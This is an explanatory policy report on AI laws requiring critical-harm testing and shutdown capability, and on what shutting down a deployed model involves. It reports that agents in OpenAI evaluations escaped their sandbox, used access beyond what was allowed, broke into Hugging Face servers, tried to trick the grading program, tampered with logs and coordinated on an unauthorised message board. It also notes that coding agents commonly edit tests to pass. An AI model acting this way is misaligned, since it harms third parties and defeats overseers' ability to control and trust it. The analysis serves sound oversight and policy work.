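# Critical-harm testing and shutdown requirements in AI law: what it means to fully shut down a deployed model

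## What the laws and bills require, and how a deployed model runs

Since 2024, lawmakers in California and the US Congress have tried to require developers of the most powerful AI models to test whether a model could cause or enable mass casualties or very large damage, and to keep the ability to shut it down. California's Senate Bill 1047 contained both requirements, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to publish how they manage such risks but has no shutdown requirement. In 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers, the shutdown requirement returned in a federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, and in recommendations from Newsom's administration to the California Legislature.

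Anyone who has to comply with such a duty, or check that a company complies, needs to work out what would have to happen to shut the model down within, for example, an hour.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. Officials would first have to find the buildings where the system was running. Data centres also have backup power on site, which kept them operating in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. And it is unclear who has the legal authority to order a power cut. The paper rates a power cut as a weak backstop even where it would be most useful, against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.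 So stopping a model falls mostly to the developer and its business partners, and how much work that takes depends on how they run it.

### How a deployed model runs

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are stored as ordinary files. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The model runs only when somebody loads a copy of the weights into the memory of AI chips and feeds it inputs, a process engineers call inference. Turning a model off therefore means ending inference, which can leave the files intact.

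A single chip has too little memory for a model of that size, so the operator splits each copy across a group of chips that compute together. The group with its loaded copy is called a replica. One replica can answer many users at once, but a popular service needs a large number of them. The developer spreads them over data centres in different regions, partly for capacity and partly to keep the service running if any one site is lost. Each replica can keep running if any other fails.

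A request starts when a person types into an app or a customer's program sends a message through the developer's programming interface (API). A gateway checks the account and its permissions. A router then picks a replica with spare capacity, the replica generates the answer piece by piece, and filters may check the text on its way back. Management software watches the replicas and starts a new one whenever one fails. In an emergency, engineers who kill replicas without first changing that software's instructions may find replacements running minutes later. Closing the gateway is faster and cuts off all its outside users, but the replicas stay loaded and continue any work that reaches them by another route.

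Customers also commonly reach models through large cloud companies, which sell access to other developers' models on their own platforms, using their own customer accounts, gateways and data centres. Closing the developer's gateway does not cut off this access. The cloud company has to act too, or the developer needs a technical way to shut down the model on the cloud company's service. Which of these applies depends on contracts and engineering details that an outsider cannot guess.

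Shutdown is more complicated for agents, which are models connected to software tools so that they can carry out tasks in many steps. The program that holds the tools often runs on the customer's computer and sends a request to the model each time it needs a decision. Once the model stops answering, the agent can make no further decisions with it, but anything the agent has already started, such as a script or a rented server, continues. Some agent programs also switch to another company's model when the first one fails to respond, so the task may go on even though the first model is off.

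Many customers also pay to fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own data. This can produce a small add-on file that works only on top of the original model, and so stops when the original stops, or a complete new set of weights with its own replicas. A complete set can keep running after the original stops, so the developer needs a record of where each one runs.

The developer's own staff use models as well, often for months before release, to write code, run experiments and test the model itself. The incident that prompted much of the 2026 legislation began during this kind of internal use. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal evaluation with a model that OpenAI had not released.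 Cutting off public access to ChatGPT would not have stopped the breach.

Finally, copies may exist on machines that neither the developer nor a partner controls, because the developer published the weights or somebody stole them. Allowing more time for a shutdown would not help the developer shut down those copies.

### How a law picks out the models it covers

These requirements apply only to developers whose models the law covers. Legislators want to cover dangerous models, but danger is hard to measure, and a company needs to know its duties early, ideally before it starts training. The laws and bills therefore use the amount of computation, its cost, and the developer's revenue as proxies for danger.

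The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) combined the first two. A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation counts by regulation, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. Analyzing an earlier draft in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection offered the $100 million threshold as a reassurance to smaller companies, since only a new act of the Legislature could change it.

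Because a model must meet both conditions, whether it is covered depends partly on the price of computation. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Then 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the training run costs about $139 million and the model is covered. At $1 an hour, the same run costs $69 million and the model is not covered. The price of computation has tended to fall, so the dollar floor would probably have become the deciding condition and exempted larger and larger training runs over time.

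SB 1047 counted a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a derivative if the fine-tuning stayed under the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition leaves out fine-tunes costing $10 million or less, which are the kind most customers buy.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law now in force, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with no condition on training cost. The count includes the first training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one whose annual gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold must still publish a basic report on each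 new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) again measures computing by price, without an operation count. It covers an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year.

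SB 53 and the federal bill both set a $500 million revenue test, but they count different revenue. SB 53 counts everything the company earns, so a firm with a large advertising business is a large frontier developer from the first day, even if its model has earned nothing. The federal bill counts only revenue from the covered technology itself. On a strict reading, a model released in March 2027 would have no revenue for 2026, and its operator would have no duties under the Act until January 2028. The department might avoid that result by treating successive versions of a model as one technology, and the bill would require it to revise both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. As drafted, though, the bill is most likely to miss the newest and most capable model. It would also miss a model that the company keeps to itself, since it covers only systems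 offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast noted that the bill would therefore apparently not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction.

### SB 1047, the veto and SB 53

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, passed the Assembly on August 28, 2024 and the Senate a day later. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to build in a way to carry out a full shutdown and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and operators of very large computing clusters would have needed their own way to shut down a customer's resources.

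Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might have to act alone.

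Newsom had a fair point that computation is a poor measure of danger, but his veto message contains no objection to testing as such or to the shutdown duty. He also dropped the objection about size when he signed SB 53 exactly a year later. That law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of where a model is used. The two bills differ in how much they require of developers.

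Senator Wiener responded to the veto by saying that voluntary commitments from industry are unenforceable and that the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Newsom announced that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, would help lead the work on safeguards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote its recommendations into SB 53.

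For a few weeks, that bill included a weaker version of the shutdown duty. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), proposed amendments that would have required a developer to disclose whether it could still shut down a model under its control in a critical incident. The committee stressed that the amendments required only disclosure, so a developer could have complied by publishing that it had no such ability. The committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025), published on September 11, no longer lists the disclosure among the bill's requirements, and the enacted text does not mention shutdown. By September 11, amendments had also dropped the annual outside audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

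SB 53's remaining requirements on testing are indirect. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, the law's counterpart to critical harm, and must publish summaries of its assessments when it deploys a new model. The statute does not prescribe a test or a passing mark, but it does require the developer to comply with its own framework. A company that includes a particular test in its framework is therefore legally required to run it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The same reasoning would apply to a shutdown plan if a company included one.

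New York and Illinois have followed the same general approach. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared state and international rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that several measures recur, including a written safety framework, its publication and an assessment of the model's risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The reported duties of both laws do not include a shutdown capability.

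### The proposals of 2026

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require covered companies to keep the technical means to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It would not require companies to test models for dangerous capabilities, which makes it almost the reverse of SB 53. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast, and wants the shutdown bill to pass before the current Congress ends. In late November, the shutdown bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

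In September, California Governor Newsom gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes in the law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The changes were to include a way to require a kill switch, a measure in the bill he had vetoed. He had also signed two laws that year, SB 813 and AB 1405, to set standards for outside evaluators and register them, but neither requires developers to hire one.

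Newsom presented the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals. The state would set baseline standards, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. SB 1047 did not expressly require such a demonstration.

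These recommendations are non-binding. As of December 5 there is no bill text, because legislators can't introduce bills until they return to Sacramento on December 7. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks the prospects for legislation are good because Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to follow through.

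*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares three broader proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill relies on independent verification organisations to review developers, and as introduced it would have overridden state laws such as SB 53. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would keep stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no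 binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately.

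The published accounts of FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE describe a power to order a halt but mention no standing duty on developers to build and maintain the means to carry one out. The AI Kill Switch Act and the California report include both. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals in general for concentrating on who decides to stop a model and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism applies most strongly to proposals that include only the power.

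Whether any of the federal texts will become law is uncertain. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that passing them will be hard even after Democrats take control of Congress in January, because President Trump is hostile to anything that might slow the industry. For now, Trump relies on a voluntary accord that the heads of the leading companies signed in September. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse and must be reintroduced to be considered again.

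The table gives the position on December 5, 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Testing for severe harm | Shutdown capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Required before use or release | Required before training |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No set tests; large developers must publish and follow their own method of assessment | Not required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework | Not among its reported duties |
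| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Safety framework; annual independent audits from 2028 | Not among its reported duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In House committee | Not required | Required |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committee; revision outlined in November | Review by independent verification organisations | Not among its reported duties; government could block models |
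| MONITOR Act | Proposed in the Senate | Required for approval to release | Not among its reported duties; government could block models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Required, by government evaluators | Not among its reported duties; government could order a halt |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (California) | Recommendations; no bill yet | Recommended, by independent organisations | Recommended, with a demonstration |

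## Deciding whether a harm counts as critical

Once a developer knows a law covers its model, it has to decide which harms its tests and shutdown plan should address. SB 1047 called these harms "critical harms". California and New York now use "catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act uses "covered incident". These terms overlap less than they seem to. For example, an attack that kills 60 people can count under one but not another.

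Before release, a developer uses the definitions of critical harm to decide what to test for, which requires estimating how likely a harm is. If something later goes wrong, the developer uses them to decide whether it must report the event, and so has to establish what happened and whether the model caused it.

### The four kinds of critical harm in SB 1047

The enrolled text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists four kinds of critical harm. A harm counts only if a covered model or a derivative of one caused or "materially enabled" it.

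- **Weapons.** Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- **Cyberattacks.** Attacks on critical infrastructure result in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a model either carried them out or gave precise instructions for them.
- **Autonomous crime.** A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person had done it.
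- **Comparable harms.** Other grave harms to public safety and security are as severe as those above.

The bill does not define "mass casualties". Casualties ordinarily include the injured as well as the dead, but the bill sets no minimum number. A developer would have had to choose a number for its safety protocol and defend it to the Attorney General. The bill does set a figure for damage, $500 million, and would have raised it each year with inflation. But it gives no method for counting damage, so a developer could not tell whether a week of lost sales counts alongside destroyed equipment.

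Financial damage alone does not satisfy the weapons clause, so a radiological device that made a port unusable for years but injured few people would have to qualify as a comparable harm. The cyberattack clause is limited geographically because the bill defines critical infrastructure by how its loss would affect security, the economy or public health in California. An attack on a refinery in Texas might not qualify. But if a model carried out that attack with little supervision, the autonomous-crime clause would still apply, since it covers any target.

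A model can't be guilty of a crime, so applying the autonomous-crime clause means asking whether a prosecutor could show intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person had taken the same steps. If a model deletes a hospital's records because it misread a file name, a person who did the same might have been merely careless, in which case the clause would not apply. If the model identifies an access control as meant to keep it out and then bypasses it, intent would be much easier to show. The best evidence would often be the model's written reasoning, if the developer has kept it.

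The clause on comparable harms is the hardest to comply with, since nobody can design tests for an open-ended list. Legislators included it because they could not foresee every way a model might do great damage. The requirement of comparable severity limits the clause somewhat. For example, a developer could fairly argue that a cyberattack causing $300 million of damage does not qualify, because the Legislature set the threshold for cyberattacks at $500 million.

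### Whether the model made the difference

SB 1047 does not define "materially enabled", but it excludes harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. According to a guide to the bill, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have tested this by asking whether the harm would have happened without the developer's act, which is known as the "but-for" test.

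Suppose a man with some training in chemistry releases a toxic agent in a station and kills 60 people, and investigators find that he had used a covered model. The state would start with the chat logs. If they show that he failed for months and then succeeded after the model found his mistake, the state has a good case. The developer would reply that the man was skilled enough to find the mistake himself, that the answer was in a published manual, or that another company's model would have given it to him.

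Nobody can rerun the attack without the model, so both sides would have to rely on probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that someone like this attacker succeeds with the model, and p₀ the chance that he succeeds without it. If the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, the share of successful attacks that happened only because of the model is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀/p₁.

A civil court that asks whether the model more likely than not made the difference would find for the state only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. If the model raises that chance from 2% to 10%, it accounts for 80% of the attacker's chance, and the state wins. If the model raises it from 6% to 10%, it accounts for 40%, and the state loses.

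The same numbers lead to a different conclusion before release. A model that raises an attack's chance of success from 6% to 10% adds four successful attacks for every hundred attempts. That could be an unreasonable risk even though a court might not be able to trace any single attack to the model. A developer that tested only for harms it might later be blamed for would therefore test too little.

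The argument about the other company's model is harder to resolve. If either model alone would have been enough to cause the harm, removing one would not have prevented it, so under a strict but-for test, neither developer is responsible. In such cases, courts sometimes ask whether the defendant's act was a substantial factor in the harm. The phrase "materially enabled" seems broad enough to allow that test, but the bill does not require it.

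The argument about the published manual falls under a separate exclusion. A harm did not count if it came from information in the model's output that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the aim as counting only the added risk and ignoring weapon recipes that are easy to find with a search engine. The exclusion covered only information, so it did not apply to a model that broke into a power company using well-known techniques, because that harm came from what the model did.

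Even for information, the two sides could disagree about what was public. Every fact the attacker needed may have been in some journal, but not an explanation of which facts mattered or what he in particular had done wrong. SB 53 helps the state here because it excludes information only if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form".

The laws also differ on which sources count as public. Under SB 1047, the source could not be a covered model or its derivative, so a developer could have pointed to a small open-weight model that gave the same answer. As small models improved, the definition would have excluded more information. SB 53 requires a source other than a foundation model, its term for any general-purpose model trained on broad data, so developers can't make that argument.

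### How the later definitions differ

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of several large harms. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each harm must come from a single incident, whereas SB 1047 counted the combined damage from a series of cyberattacks. Under SB 53, a model that stole $20,000 from each of 100,000 people in separate frauds would have taken $2 billion but might not reach the $1 billion threshold.

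New York's RAISE Act has had two definitions. The version that passed the Legislature, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Legislature, 2025), used the term "critical harm" and set higher thresholds than a reader of SB 1047 might expect. Harm that a person inflicted through misuse counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced the harm, and the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. Mass attacks are rare, so a developer could argue that no particular attack is a probable consequence of releasing a model.

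An amendment then repealed that text. The replacement, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer uses "critical harm" and copies SB 53's definitions almost word for word. Under both laws, a fall in share value is not damage to property, so a hack that cut a company's market value by $2 billion would not cross the threshold for that reason alone. Illinois defines a critical safety incident the same way as California and New York, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026).

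| Definition | People | Damage | What the model must have done | What counts without large-scale harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: critical harm | "Mass casualties" | $500 million or more | Caused or materially enabled one of the four kinds of harm | Nothing, but a separate "safety incident" covers warning signs |
| SB 53: catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, to property | Given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful oversight; or evaded control | The risk itself, if foreseeable and material |
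| SB 53: critical safety incident | As above, or any death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to weights | As above | As above, or as described in the other columns | Deceiving the developer to defeat its controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act as passed: critical harm | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | Enabled one of the same kinds of weapon, or committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention | Nothing, but a separate "safety incident" covers warning signs |
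| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| AI Kill Switch Act: covered incident | 10 or more killed | $100 million or more, in economic damages | Acted in a way that its developer or operator did not intend | Interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction; hiding a capability, intention or action from monitoring; loss of control |

The federal bill sets lower casualty and damage thresholds than the others, but applies them only to unintended conduct by the model. Everything in its definition must also take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the bill is not necessarily the strictest of these.

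### A misuse attack that kills 60 people

Under SB 53, the attack in the station counts as a critical safety incident if the risk was foreseeable and the model's help was at expert level. The developer would have to report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The same is true under the amended RAISE Act, except that the deadline is 72 hours. SB 1047 would probably also have covered the attack, unless a court decided that 60 deaths were not mass casualties. Under the RAISE Act as passed, 60 deaths alone are too few, but a chemical attack that killed 60 people could easily have seriously injured another 40, which would be enough. Even without those injuries, the developer would probably have had to report the attack, because unauthorised use of a model was a safety incident if it gave evidence of increased risk.

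The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives no clear answer. Its damage test requires that the model's conduct "causes" the deaths and doesn't mention enabling them, and in this case a person released the toxic agent. State of mind is also a problem, because the developer did not intend its model to help a poisoner, but the model did what its user asked. The attack might still fall under the bill's definition of loss of control, which covers a model pursuing a goal that its "developer or operator" did not intend. The bill defines neither word, but it lists operators and users separately, so the attacker was probably a user and his goals were not the operator's. On that reading, though, every successful attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules would be a loss of control.

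Whether a harm counts as critical also depends on the weapon. Suppose an attacker uses the model's instructions to hack a water treatment plant, directing each step himself, and 60 people die. SB 1047 would have covered precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 does not cover this attack, because it involved no weapon on the law's list, a person supervised the model throughout, and the model did not evade anyone's control. For the same reasons, SB 53 does not cover help with an ordinary bomb. A company that tested only for the harms in SB 53 could miss some of the most obvious ways a model could help someone kill 60 people.

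### An autonomous cyberattack that costs $300 million

Suppose a customer's agent, told to fix a billing fault, breaks into a payment network on its own initiative. Nobody is hurt, but the repairs and lost business come to $300 million.

The Kill Switch Act clearly covers this attack, because the conduct was unintended, the $300 million in damage exceeds the bill's $100 million threshold, and no test was under way. None of the state definitions of large-scale harm covers it, because their thresholds are $500 million and $1 billion. Part of the $300 million may not count under SB 53, which measures damage to or loss of property, while the federal bill measures economic damages. A larger attack could therefore cost $1.5 billion in lost business and still not meet SB 53's threshold.

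SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would probably have required a report anyway. Both defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own in a way no user requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Neither required any damage. SB 53 has no equivalent. Its loss-of-control category requires a death or injury, so the developer would have to report the $300 million attack only if the agent had also deceived the developer. The attack would still matter for the company's risk assessments, because the company could hardly keep treating a billion-dollar version as unforeseeable.

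### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 breach is a harder case because it involved both real harm to another company and a test the developer itself had set up. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the events to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages they were allowed to use. The agents were working on tasks they could not complete without internet access. By May 26, some had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

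In late June, agents in a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that it could continue. The agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7.

The agents found another flaw within two days. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability, and was relying on an isolated sandbox to contain them. Once on the internet, the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, and between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one machine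 and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the breach to its own models on July 20, after a separate alert, and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by July 23, but on July 29 it found another version still running.

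Staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised message board. The agents worked for days on ways to trick the program that scored their answers, and tried to tamper with logs. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

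At a hearing on August 10, an official of California's emergency office testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. This is plainly right for the categories that require injury or enormous damage. That leaves only the category for deception, which Arnold and Llerena analyzed soon after the breach. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, though it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Their main doubt was whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", since the financial harm was limited and no one was injured.

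The August findings strengthen the case for deception, since tampering with logs is hard to explain except as an attempt to mislead whoever reads them. It is still unclear whether the findings meet the law's standard for risk. Catastrophic risk includes an unsupervised cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage, and these agents had shown that they could find unknown flaws and take over another company's servers without help. That seems relevant, but so would almost any large advance in hacking ability, and the law has no test for how much is material.

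KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different reason why SB 53 did not apply: the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes deceptive behaviour only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which is designed to measure whether models can find and exploit security flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

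Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and it probably would have, as a safety incident. The agents acted on their own, technical controls failed badly, and the bill required only that these events demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. The developer would have had 72 hours to report the incident. The original RAISE Act leads to much the same result. The breach itself was not a critical harm under either text.

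The breach would be a covered incident under the federal bill on several grounds if the bill did not exclude testing. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend, got around its safety restrictions and tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

A lawyer for the developer would argue that the whole incident happened during structured testing, because the agents were working on evaluation tasks throughout and broke into Hugging Face to get a better score. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets further conditions, including a controlled environment. The lawyer would conclude that "other structured testing" must cover tests that do not meet those conditions, so it does not matter that OpenAI lost control of the environment.

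The government would answer that the test ended at the edge of the sandbox. The question under the bill is whether an occurrence took place outside testing, and the break-in took place on the production servers of a company that had not agreed to any test. Nobody at OpenAI had structured that part of the incident. The exclusion presumably exists so that developers can safely provoke bad behaviour without filing a report each time, and that reason no longer applies once the behaviour harms somebody else.

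The government has the better argument, at least for what happened at Hugging Face, though the cheating and log tampering inside the sandbox probably fall within the exclusion. But the text does not settle the question, and its drafters may never have considered it, since the draft is dated July 13, the last day of the attack and eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment would remove the doubt.

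The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, which leaves out the research model. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, so the bill could have applied to part of the breach if the model had met the revenue test.

### Damage or behaviour

After the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked outside systems during testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of these incidents triggered SB 53. Critics blame the law's reliance on actual damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of its four incident categories require actual harm, and that a government has little need for a special report to learn that more than 50 people have died. They also object to the deception category because a developer may have to investigate for weeks to find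 out whether it must report, when reports are supposed to start that kind of investigation.

The emergency office replies that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Damage thresholds are useful because they apply whether the model disobeyed or did exactly what a malicious user asked, and because outsiders can check them without reading the model's reasoning. But financial damage takes time to calculate, and a company that has just found an intruder in its systems is unlikely to know within 15 days whether the total will be $80 million or $120 million.

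A trigger based on behaviour could have required OpenAI to report the events of May before the agents ran code at Hugging Face. If the Kill Switch Act had applied, and OpenAI had recognised the internet access of May 26 as a loss of control, it would have had to report by June 10. The agents first ran code at Hugging Face on July 11. The exclusion for testing might not have applied, since at least some of the agents involved in May were in training runs, which are not obviously tests. But the trigger would still have depended on someone at OpenAI seeing how serious the access was, and in June the company's responders looked at similar activity and let the evaluation continue.

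The federal bill's behavioural triggers are also too broad. Its definition of loss of control covers any unintended goal, and the examples it lists are only illustrations. Taken literally, the definition includes a coding agent that edits the tests it was told to pass. Such behaviour is common. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Another trigger is the concealment of an "intention", which a developer would have to infer from the model's reasoning or internal activity. A company that reported everything within these definitions could overwhelm the department with trivial cases, but if it used its own judgment about what to report, it would risk a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

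Behavioural triggers also do little about misuse. In the station attack, the model may never have disobeyed an instruction from the person using it, hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. A law needs some measure of harm to cover that case, preferably one that does not depend on the attacker's choice of weapon.

Arnold and Llerena suggest choosing what developers report by how much the government would learn from it. Developers would report surprising events, signs of advanced biological or hacking ability, and security failures, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The narrow definitions would apply only to more burdensome duties. This makes sense because an unnecessary report wastes some staff time, while an unnecessary shutdown could cut off every customer. SB 1047 made a similar division, using critical harm as the standard for releasing a model and the broader category of safety incident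 as the standard for reporting. The Kill Switch Act uses a single definition for both reports and emergency orders, so broadening it to get more early warnings would also widen the government's power to order a shutdown.

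## Testing a model for critical harm

Testers identify the abilities a model would need to cause mass casualties and measure them with safe tasks, because a conclusive direct test would require causing the harm. Anyone who relies on the results then has to judge how strongly success on the safe tasks suggests that the model could carry out the dangerous ones.

SB 1047, as passed by the California Legislature, required a testing procedure before training and an assessment before release. The procedure had to cover the model and its derivatives, and explain how it dealt with later changes such as fine-tuning, access to new tools and the removal of safeguards. The assessment had to establish whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill also prohibited release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable.

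Those two standards call for different tests. A model whose filters stop every dangerous request could still be capable of enabling a mass poisoning if someone got round the filters. The capability assessment is therefore best read as applying to the model without its safeguards, and the risk limit as applying to the model as people would use it. SB 53 lets developers choose their tests, but the same distinction applies when a company writes its framework.

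### From a legal harm to a task

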